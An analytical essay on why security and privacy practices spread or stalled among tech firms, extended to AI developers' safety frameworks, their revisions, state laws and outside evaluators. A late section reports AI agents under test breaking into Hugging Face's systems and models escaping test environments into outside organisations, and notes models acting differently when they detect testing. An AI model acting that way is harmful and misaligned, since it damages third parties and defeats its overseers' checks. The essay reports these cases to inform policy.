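The Act adds public authorities to the few parties that know about a flaw before it is fixed. In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that governments would hold a list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or misuse. The final version lets the authority that first receives a report delay passing it on in exceptional cases. This limits how many people know about the flaw, but it does not answer the objection that a government might use the flaw itself. The warning carries less weight than it would for flaws nobody has exploited, because at least one attacker already knows about each reported flaw.

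The Act could also mean more work for the maintainers of projects such as cURL. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to report it to the component's maintainers. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it will also have to share the code, which would help the maintainers more than another report.

The US government made the voluntary practice mandatory for its own civilian agencies. In September 2020, CISA ordered them to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy within 180 days and to extend it to all their internet-facing systems within two years. Each agency had to offer a safe harbour to people who made a good-faith effort to follow the policy, as Facebook and others had done for years. Agencies could not limit testing to approved people or forbid finders to publish, although they could ask for a reasonable period to respond first. In that respect the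 order was more generous to finders than many private bounties. It did not require agencies to pay finders, and it did not bind companies.

### Why some practices lasted

| Practice | What it takes to continue | Who notices if it stops | Reversals by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default HTTPS | Software renews the certificate | Every visitor | None on a large scale |
| Default end-to-end encryption | The company maintains the app | Users and security researchers | None among the large services |
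| Optional encryption | The company maintains the feature | The few who chose it | iCloud in Britain, Instagram |
| Coordinated disclosure | Staff answer reports | People who find flaws | cURL, for minor flaws |
| Bug bounty | Staff check reports, and someone pays | People who find flaws | cURL, Intel, part of Google's |
| Transparency report | Staff collect new figures every year or half-year | Researchers and campaigners | X, Medium, DreamHost and others |

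HTTPS certificates need renewing more often than companies publish transparency reports, but a program on the server can renew them, so nobody has to decide each year to keep HTTPS. A site owner who returned to unencrypted pages would have to do extra work and would lose visitors. But a manager must assign staff to each transparency report, and nothing in the company breaks if she assigns them to something else.

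Whether a practice lasts also depends on how much it benefits the company. Google can keep increasing its bug bounty budget because the bounties reveal flaws in its own products. A transparency report mostly benefits outsiders. The company gains a better reputation, which is worth less once reports are common and journalists have lost interest. X's new owner evidently did not think that reputation was worth keeping.

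Once the law requires a report, a company can no longer choose each year whether to publish it, but the law covers only some reports. X must report on its moderation in Europe but can stop publishing the demands it receives from the American government.

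## Which firms waited or refused, and what explains it

Some large firms adopted these practices years after their rivals or never did. The table compares the five practices among large firms, with lags in years from the first mover. The bounty row starts with Google because Netscape's 1995 programme had almost no followers for 15 years.

| Practice | First mover | Lag to the third large rival | Lag to the last known adopter | Main crisis | Main holdouts |
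|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Microsoft published a policy in July 2010, but others already followed the practice | No reliable date | No reliable date | None, though finders threatened to publish | Unclear |
| Bug bounty | Google, January 2010 | 3 (Microsoft or Yahoo) | 9 (Apple, open to all) | None | Oracle, which rejected bounties in 2015 |
| Transparency report | Google, April 2010 | 3 (Microsoft) | 5 (Amazon) | Snowden disclosures | Bell Canada, WeChat, Stripe |
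| Default HTTPS | Google's Gmail, January 2010 | 4 (Yahoo Mail) | Unknown | Firesheep, then Snowden | WebMD, still without HTTPS around 2016 |
| Default end-to-end encryption | Apple's iMessage, October 2011 | 4.5 (Viber) | 12 (Messenger) | Snowden disclosures | WeChat, QQ, Telegram, TikTok |

In all four rows with dates, the third large rival took three to four and a half years to adopt the practice. The last known adopter took five to twelve years, so a quick start is little help in predicting how long the slowest firms will take.

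Holdouts can also matter more than their size suggests. Upturn's *What ISPs Can See* points out that Netflix alone accounted for about 35 percent of the data North Americans downloaded, so encrypting it would sharply raise the share of traffic that was encrypted. But a film in the highest resolution could take more than 40 gigabytes, while WebMD's page on pancreatic cancer took less than two megabytes and revealed far more about the reader to an eavesdropper.

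### What the comparative studies found

Gupta began with the writer Nassim Taleb's observation that almost all drinks sold in the United States are kosher, though fewer than 0.3 percent of Americans keep kosher. Because people who keep kosher refuse other drinks and everyone else will accept kosher ones, producers find it simplest to make only kosher drinks. Gupta asked whether a small, stubborn company could set a privacy standard in the same way.

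He compared HTTPS, two-factor login, encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor, using published adoption figures and conversations with people in the industry. His answer was mostly no. The companies that set standards tended to be large or unusually well placed, as Google was with its browser and search engine. Practices spread more easily when they used open standards and more slowly when they inconvenienced users. The cost to other companies did not seem to matter once a major firm backed a practice.

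Four cases are too few to settle this, and some of the adoption figures are admitted guesses. The claim about cost looks too strong. Techdirt's *Netflix Moving To Encrypted Streams* (2015) quotes Netflix as saying that, after engineering work on its servers, it now believed it could deploy HTTPS at a "significant" but justified cost. Cost seems to have affected when Netflix adopted HTTPS, though it did not prevent the move.

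Taleb's mechanism did work in a case that came after Gupta's paper. Apple's Safari had about 18 percent of the browser market when Apple refused certificates that lasted more than 398 days. Certificates short enough for Safari also worked in every other browser, so issuers had no reason to sell two kinds. A minority of users was enough, but only because one large company made the decision for all of them. Encrypted messaging lacks this compatibility, because someone who insists on it can't use it with friends who have a different app.

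New America's Open Technology Institute drew up timelines for default encryption of traffic, two-factor login and transparency reports. New America's *Key Lessons* lists nine factors that recurred:

- a big crisis
- a large first mover
- a second crisis, or many small ones
- years of pressure from privacy advocates
- some benefit for the company
- scorecards
- public pressure from policymakers
- technical standards
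- tools that expose a problem or make it easier to fix

Google went first in all three cases, and New America, which discloses that Google is one of its funders, advises campaigners to press Google or its competitors. A more serious problem is that New America chose three practices that almost all the major companies had already adopted. The factors these cases share might be just as common among practices that failed to spread.

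Amanda Reid and Evan Ringel argue in a 2025 paper that the largest companies publish transparency reports to gain legitimacy and that small and midsize ones copy them, according to UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New article*. Their earlier study with Pendleton, which examined 88 reports, provides some evidence of copying. It found that 78 of the companies used the word "transparency" in the title of the report or its web page. Google had introduced the name "transparency report" in 2010, and firms were free to choose another, as TikTok did with its "Information Requests Report".

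The coders also classed 65 of the 88 companies as driven by their own values, but they judged this from what the companies wrote about themselves. The sample contains only firms that published, so it can't explain why others refused. Small firms didn't always wait for large ones. The Californian provider Sonic.net began reporting in April 2012, before Microsoft, Apple, Facebook or Amazon.

### Does the business model predict who refuses?

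A simpler explanation is that companies refuse practices that would cost them data they sell or use. Twelve cases allow a rough test.

| Firm and practice | Would it cost the firm useful data? | What the firm did | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, HTTPS for Gmail | No | Went first | Yes |
| Google, transparency reports | No | Went first | Yes |
| Apple, encrypted iMessage | No | Went first | Yes |
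| Facebook, encrypted Messenger | Yes | Adopted 12 years after Apple | Yes |
| Google, removing third-party cookies | Yes | Abandoned the plan | Yes |
| Advertising networks, Do Not Track | Yes | Mostly ignored it | Yes |
| WhatsApp, encrypted messages | Not WhatsApp, but perhaps its owner | Finished 4.5 years after Apple | Unclear |
| Microsoft, bounties | No | Resisted until 2013 | No |
| Apple, bounties | No | Opened to all 9 years after Google | No |
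| Oracle, bounties | No | Refused | No |
| Amazon, transparency reports | No | Started 5 years after Google | No |
| Netflix, HTTPS | No | Still preparing 5 years after Gmail | No |

All three firms or groups with a clear conflict of interest delayed or refused. The other five that delayed or refused had no such conflict, so a firm's business model is a better guide to which practices it will resist than to whether it will be slow in general. The twelve cases are not a random sample, and it is easy to spot a conflict of interest after a company has refused.

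Google's enthusiasm for HTTPS fits the hypothesis well, because an advertising company could support HTTPS without giving up any data it used. Gmail's encryption kept eavesdroppers out, but Google could still read the mail on its own servers. Network operators did lose data. The Intercept (2014) reported that Verizon and AT&T had inserted tracking codes into mobile traffic without users' consent, a practice that HTTPS makes much harder.

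WhatsApp is hard to classify. Its owner made its money from advertising, but WhatsApp carried no ads, and its founders had chosen encryption before the sale. It fits the hypothesis if judged by the service's own business model, which did not conflict with encryption, but is a counterexample if judged by its owner's. Choosing between these definitions after seeing the result would make the hypothesis impossible to refute.

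### Law, governments, workload and pride

Legal risk can slow or speed the adoption of a practice. Even American companies that wanted to publish the number of secret surveillance orders they received could not do so until the government let them. But Gupta argues that a widely adopted security practice can become a legal minimum. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action against the hotel group Wyndham, which had no firewall and was hacked three times, and against ASUS, whose routers came with "admin" as both username and password. Both companies had glaring security faults, so a firm that was only somewhat behind its rivals on security faced less legal risk.

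The large American phone companies published no transparency reports before 2014, possibly because they depend on governments for licences and often sell to them. But Verizon, Comcast and AT&T had all published one by April 2014, more than a year before Amazon did in June 2015. Dependence on government better explains the behaviour of Chinese companies. Tencent disclosed more about its governance after a government crackdown on the industry, but still published nothing about official demands for user data.

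Workload explains some of the cases that the business model does not. Microsoft was receiving more than 250,000 messages a year about possible flaws before it agreed to pay for any, and Netflix had to encrypt a very large volume of video. Workload is a less convincing explanation for Apple, which had far more money than many of the firms that started bounty programs before it did. A habit of secrecy may have mattered more there, since Apple's lawyers once tried to stop a speaker from discussing flaws in its products, but one incident is weak evidence.

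Executives may also find it hard to reverse a public position. Oracle's security chief ridiculed bug bounties in 2015, and a Microsoft executive had promised that his company would never pay for flaws while he worked there, though Microsoft later changed its policy. Companies can also break promises to adopt a practice, as happened with Do Not Track.

### Do Not Track, a practice that failed

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites not to follow them from site to site. When it was on, the browser added a short marker to every request. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the marker as a way to express a preference. The marker did not block tracking, and each site decided whether to respect it.

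The setting itself spread quickly. PPC Land traces it to a Firefox add-on that the researchers Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built in July 2009. The FTC called for such a system in December 2010. Microsoft included it in Internet Explorer 9 on 14 March 2011, Mozilla added it to Firefox eight days later, and Apple's Safari and Google's Chrome both had it by November 2012. The main browsers took 20 months to adopt it, while each of the four practices with known dates took about three years or more to reach its third large rival.

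The companies that would receive Do Not Track requests also made a promise. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012), firms that delivered nearly 90 percent of behavioural advertisements, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, committed to Do Not Track in February 2012, and the FTC could enforce the commitment. But the pledge referred to technology from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that writes web standards, and its working group had not agreed on what "tracking" meant and never did.

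Microsoft then turned the signal on for people who chose the quick setup of Internet Explorer 10. The draft standard required browsers to send nothing until a user had made a choice, and advertisers complained that the signal reflected Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, changed the widely used Apache web server to ignore the signal from that browser, though the change lasted only a month. The default would have protected people who never open their settings, but it gave advertisers an excuse to ignore people who had turned the signal on themselves.

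The law firm Perkins Coie (2013) describes a late attempt at compromise by the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body. The alliance proposed limiting companies' ability to keep the addresses of pages a person had visited, while letting them continue to collect and use the person's presumed interests, such as travel. The working group rejected this in July 2013, after nearly two years and thousands of emails. The alliance left in September and, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, turned to expanding its own opt-out scheme.

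Yahoo, which had joined the 2012 pledge, later stopped honouring the signal, saying in eWeek's *Yahoo Backs Away From 'Do Not Track' Despite Its Promise* that no single standard had been "adopted by the broader tech industry". If every company waits for the others to adopt a standard, none will. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) told members. Google, another signatory, still offers the setting in Chrome, but its *Turn "Do Not Track" on or off* warns that most websites, including Google's own, don't change their behaviour when they receive the signal.

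Users seem to have wanted Do Not Track. In a 2018 survey of 503 American adults by DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, 23.1 percent said they had deliberately turned the setting on, according to Search Engine Journal's *DuckDuckGo Warns that Google Does Not Respect ‘Do Not Track’ Browser Setting*. Sampling error is about four points either way, and people may misremember their settings, but the share is still several times the 6.4 percent of Google users who had two-factor login in 2015.

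Do Not Track failed despite having at least four of New America's nine factors, so having several of them does not guarantee success. Large companies moved first, the FTC and the White House applied pressure, a simple add-on demonstrated the idea, and Soghoian, whom New America credits for the spread of other practices, campaigned for privacy throughout. Do Not Track also partly had a fifth factor, because it had a technical standard but no agreement on what the standard meant.

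The alliance's compromise suggests that advertisers resisted because they wanted to keep the interest profiles they use, since it offered to give up browsing records but not those profiles. Critics usually blame the lack of legal force, and the advertisers themselves blamed the missing definition. A definition that protected the profiles would probably have won the industry's support and changed little for users.

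The history since 2020 helps separate these explanations. Global Privacy Control is a browser signal like Do Not Track, but it asks only that sites not sell or share personal data. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, notes that California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks the state's privacy law. It also notes that adoption has been slow but broader than Do Not Track's. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), California will require every browser to offer the signal from 2027.

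Legal force helped, but many advertisers still did not act on the browser signal. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) tested three ways of opting out on websites in California. After an opt-out, advertising code kept loading and advertising cookies kept appearing, and most advertisers either did not use the industry's system for passing on people's choices or used it inconsistently. Filling in a site's own opt-out form worked better than the browser signal. These results do not prove that any particular firm sold the data, but they suggest a good deal of decoupling even where a regulator can impose fines.

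### Tor and encrypted email

Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several servers. It had about 1.7 million users in 2016, and Gupta puts its share of desktop browsing below 1 percent. He blames the low share on inconvenience, since pages took three to four times as long to load and users had to avoid many ordinary habits, such as logging in to accounts under their real names. No large browser maker built Tor into its product as the default, so ordinary users had to seek it out, whereas they got HTTPS automatically.

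End-to-end encrypted email has existed since the early 1990s, yet Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo Mail have not made it the default. WhatsApp could update everyone's app at once, but an email provider doesn't control the software its users' correspondents have. A provider that encrypted mail this way would also no longer be able to search it or filter spam on its servers. Either the technical difficulty or the conflict with the business could explain why these providers held back, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered.

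### Where the two theories fit

Neither the Bass model nor institutional isomorphism predicts which firms adopt first. The Bass model gives every firm the same chance of adopting on its own, and institutional isomorphism describes how firms respond to existing pressures. First movers mostly had reasons of their own. Netscape had lost the public's confidence, Google had come under attack and wanted surveillance law reformed, and Apple wanted to sell iPhones. Tolbert and Zucker found a similar pattern among cities that reformed their civil service early.

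The Bass model's two terms describe different practices in the middle period. Transparency reports resemble the crisis example, because very different kinds of firms suddenly began publishing them after June 2013. Facebook's bug bounty resembles imitation, because its team decided to start one after lunch with the man who ran Google's. Coercive pressure best explains the late stages of both HTTPS adoption and the move to shorter certificate lifetimes, since browser makers set deadlines that even reluctant firms met.

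Holdouts are harder for both to explain. The Bass model leaves a firm that never adopts out of N, the number of eventual adopters, and researchers can always choose N after the fact. Do Not Track looks like a quick success if N counts browsers, but a failure if it counts the websites that changed their behaviour.

Institutional isomorphism has the same weakness, because it can be used to explain either outcome. Do Not Track had coercive pressure from the White House, normative pressure from a standards body, and imitation among rival browsers. If websites had complied, researchers could have cited all three. Since websites did not, researchers can call the browser setting an example of decoupling or say that advertisers followed the norms of their own industry. Reid and colleagues attribute transparency reports to a "complex admixture of forces", which may well be true but rules out very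 little. Researchers could test the theory by naming the pressure and the expected date beforehand, as they could have done for Apple's certificate limit of September 2020.

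## 2023–2026: safety commitments among AI developers

AI developers began making voluntary safety commitments in 2023. Supporters often speak of a race to the top, in which one developer's strict policy leads customers, employees and governments to expect as much from its rivals, and each company tries to look at least as careful as the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that when one company commits to a measure, others can no longer easily call it impractical. If supporters are right, rivals should follow the first mover quickly, and commitments should grow stronger over time.

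### From one framework to twelve

The main commitment is a frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It sets a level of capability that would count as dangerous and describes the safeguards a model at that level needs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework that September.

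The dates below come from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of every public version of these documents.

| Company | First framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 9 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 9 |
| Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Cohere, Nvidia | 3 to 17 February 2025 | 16 to 17 |

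The first three companies published without a common deadline. OpenAI published 90 days after Anthropic and may have been copying it, but that is little time to write such a policy, so OpenAI may have started before it saw Anthropic's. METR's advocacy could also have reached both companies. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to publish their safety policies, and set out what these should contain. That request may explain OpenAI's timing just as well as imitation does.

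At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven companies published theirs within 15 days of one another that month, more than a year after Anthropic published its own. This timing is what one would expect if the deadline prompted them to publish.

The practice still spread faster than the security practices did. Meta, the third large rival to adopt it (not counting the Korean company Naver), took 16 months, compared with three to four and a half years for the security practices with known dates. But Do Not Track also spread quickly among browsers before it failed.

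The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) listed at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, more than double the number before 2025. Growth then stopped, and Zhu still counted 12 in September 2026.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. If neither counts, 12 of the 20 signatories have kept their promise to publish a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign the commitments. Some companies without a published framework may have one that outsiders cannot see, because the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires its signatories to give their frameworks to the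 European Commission's AI Office.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so.

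| Company | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| A company with every rival's best practice | 54% | 75% |

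For the last row, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest score that any company had earned on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company with all these scores would have G42's risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group, Nvidia's emergency drills and Anthropic's anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy. It would score three times the median and 20 points more than Anthropic.

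This gap is some evidence against the idea of a race to the top. Google copied Mozilla's basic $500 reward when it started its bug bounty, but AI developers have mostly not copied one another's strictest clauses, even though the clauses are public. The gap is widest in governance, although companies could borrow many governance practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit, and none includes a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

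The low scores themselves are less meaningful, since the criteria describe an ideal that even Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. A leading developer may also be unable to reach the 54 percent. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies with the most capable models, and a company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model can easily promise a great deal. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

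The study covers only what companies wrote. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests.

### Weaker versions, and the pledge Anthropic dropped

Zhu followed individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 that changed in substance, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, set one threshold at AI that could speed up AI research to about twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

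The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. Counting each addition as a strengthening lowers the weakened share to 48 percent. Neither figure weights commitments by importance, so dropping a pledge to pause counts the same as narrowing a reporting rule. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person repeated it independently.

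In their own accounts of revisions to their frameworks, companies clearly identified 36 percent of the changes, hinted at another 34 percent, and did not mention the remaining 30 percent. xAI published no account of any revision. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a new file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

Anthropic made its best-known change publicly. Its policy had committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the promises to pause unilaterally and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long explanation of its reasons as proof that companies can revise frameworks openly. But Zhu found 86 changes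 in the revision, 27 of which the explanation did not mention, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment and four strengthened one.

Even before version 3.0, several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals did. In its earlier text, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's 2025 version allows a similar adjustment, and Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk it would add beyond what competitors have already released. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, defends flexibility because fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That is a real problem for any one company,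 but if all the leading developers have such a clause, a single careless one gives the others a reason to lower their safeguards.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

Several of the Seoul signatories had made similar promises before. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the model weights, and encourage outsiders to report flaws, but nobody set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

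*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments using 30 yes-or-no questions, answered from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

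Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but its individual company scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this also scores zero, so the score measures disclosure more than security.

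### Bounties, safe harbour and the Frontier Model Forum

One White House commitment extended bug bounties to AI by asking companies to offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding flaws in their AI systems. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had such a scheme and whether its existing bug bounty covered AI. The 16 companies earned only 11 of the 32 possible points, or 34 percent, and eight earned none. Undisclosed programs are unlikely to explain the low scores, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it.

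Testers also need protection from lawsuits. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and others, which found that AI companies' rules for outside testers were unclear and uneven, and that testers might hold back for fear of legal action. Around 2010, Facebook promised in writing not to sue people who reported security flaws, so AI developers had an example to copy. The evidence on both practices ends in 2024, and companies may have improved since.

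Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks and gives members a way to share information about risks. Its six members had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership probably explains little of that gap, since the Forum's members are among the largest developers and were all in the first group to sign. No member can keep a rival's model off the market, whereas browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum could reject an issuer's certificates.

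### Two scorecards and a deadline

Several groups now publish scorecards of AI developers, much as EFF did for internet companies. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 indicators of how openly a developer describes the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself and its use. It was published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and according to Zhu, it found that transparency improved at first and then declined. The decline suggests that the scorecard had no lasting effect, although transparency might have fallen further without it.

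The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers on a wider range of safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also urged Anthropic to reverse a change it had made in version 3.0 of its framework. The institute notes that companies updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so a reversal by Anthropic would be better evidence of a scorecard's influence than the fuller frameworks are.

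The timing of two frameworks supports the view that companies were responding to legal requirements. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025 and xAI replaced its framework on 30 December, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026.

Scorecards also give conflicting grades, which makes a bad grade easier to dismiss. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, whereas the other scorecards also count safety research and published test results.

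### From company policy to state law

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, these large developers must publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. They must publish any substantial change, with a justification, within 30 days. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

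The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the threshold and far less for the largest. The law also gives companies an incentive to promise little, because a company breaks it by failing to follow its own framework. Zhu's figures show no sign yet that the law has made commitments or disclosure better or worse. Among revisions with a published account, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them before 2026 and 72 percent did from 2026 on, while the share of all changes that companies did not clearly announce rose from 60 to 67 percent. These comparisons rest on three earlier revisions and five later ones.

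In December 2025, New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 with the first requirement that large developers undergo annual independent audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework to match the three states' rules. The audits will begin in 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's overview of the new rules for companies. They address the weakness King and Lenox found in the chemical industry's programme, where firms assessed themselves. How much they help will depend on whether auditors judge the quality of a company's framework as well as whether the company followed it.

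### After the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had got out of their test environments and into the systems of three outside organisations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote, in a statement of research priorities agreed at a conference in Singapore that month, that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them.

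OpenAI then asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A law would make OpenAI's rivals bear the costs that OpenAI now had to bear anyway. Engadget calls the request a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", but SB 53 dates from 2025, so the article probably means SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill.

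In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Within days, OpenAI pledged to do the same. Google was just as quick to promise encryption on Android phones in 2014, but took five years to carry out the promise in full. The new pledges can be judged by what evaluators may see and whether they may publish it, since none of the twelve frameworks had guaranteed them that freedom in 2025.

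On 29 September leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023. Tam notes that members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills for mandatory audits, incident reports and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had become law by late November.

California responded to the incidents with an executive order in September and a set of recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own, and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The recommendations still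 need legislation, but Governor Gavin Newsom has already signed two narrower laws, which his September order told state agencies to fast-track. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

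## Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Six differences weaken the comparison between security practices and AI safety. Anyone can check in seconds whether a website uses HTTPS, but it is harder to check whether AI developers keep their promises, and California is setting up a register of auditors to help. AI developers also lack some of the methods they need, may fall behind rivals if they delay a model, and face no gatekeeper like a browser maker. They may have less time to learn from crises, and it is harder to tell whether a practice they adopt makes anyone safer.

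### Outsiders cannot see the tests

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use models internally long before they release them. Safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

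The best answer so far is to let evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. This is a fair reason, but withholding evidence means the public has to trust the evaluator.

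AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, sets out what would make that trust reasonable. The signatories want evaluators to have full control over what they write, do no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A large consulting firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, may find it hard to meet the condition about other business.

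On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

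OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Some caution about access is reasonable, because an evaluator that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems in 2026, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

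### Some of the methods do not exist yet

Site owners could install Let's Encrypt's free program, and WhatsApp could build on a finished encryption protocol. AI developers have no comparable tool for keeping a very capable model under control. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks address this danger by describing open research questions instead of safeguards. All twelve companies they assessed also scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

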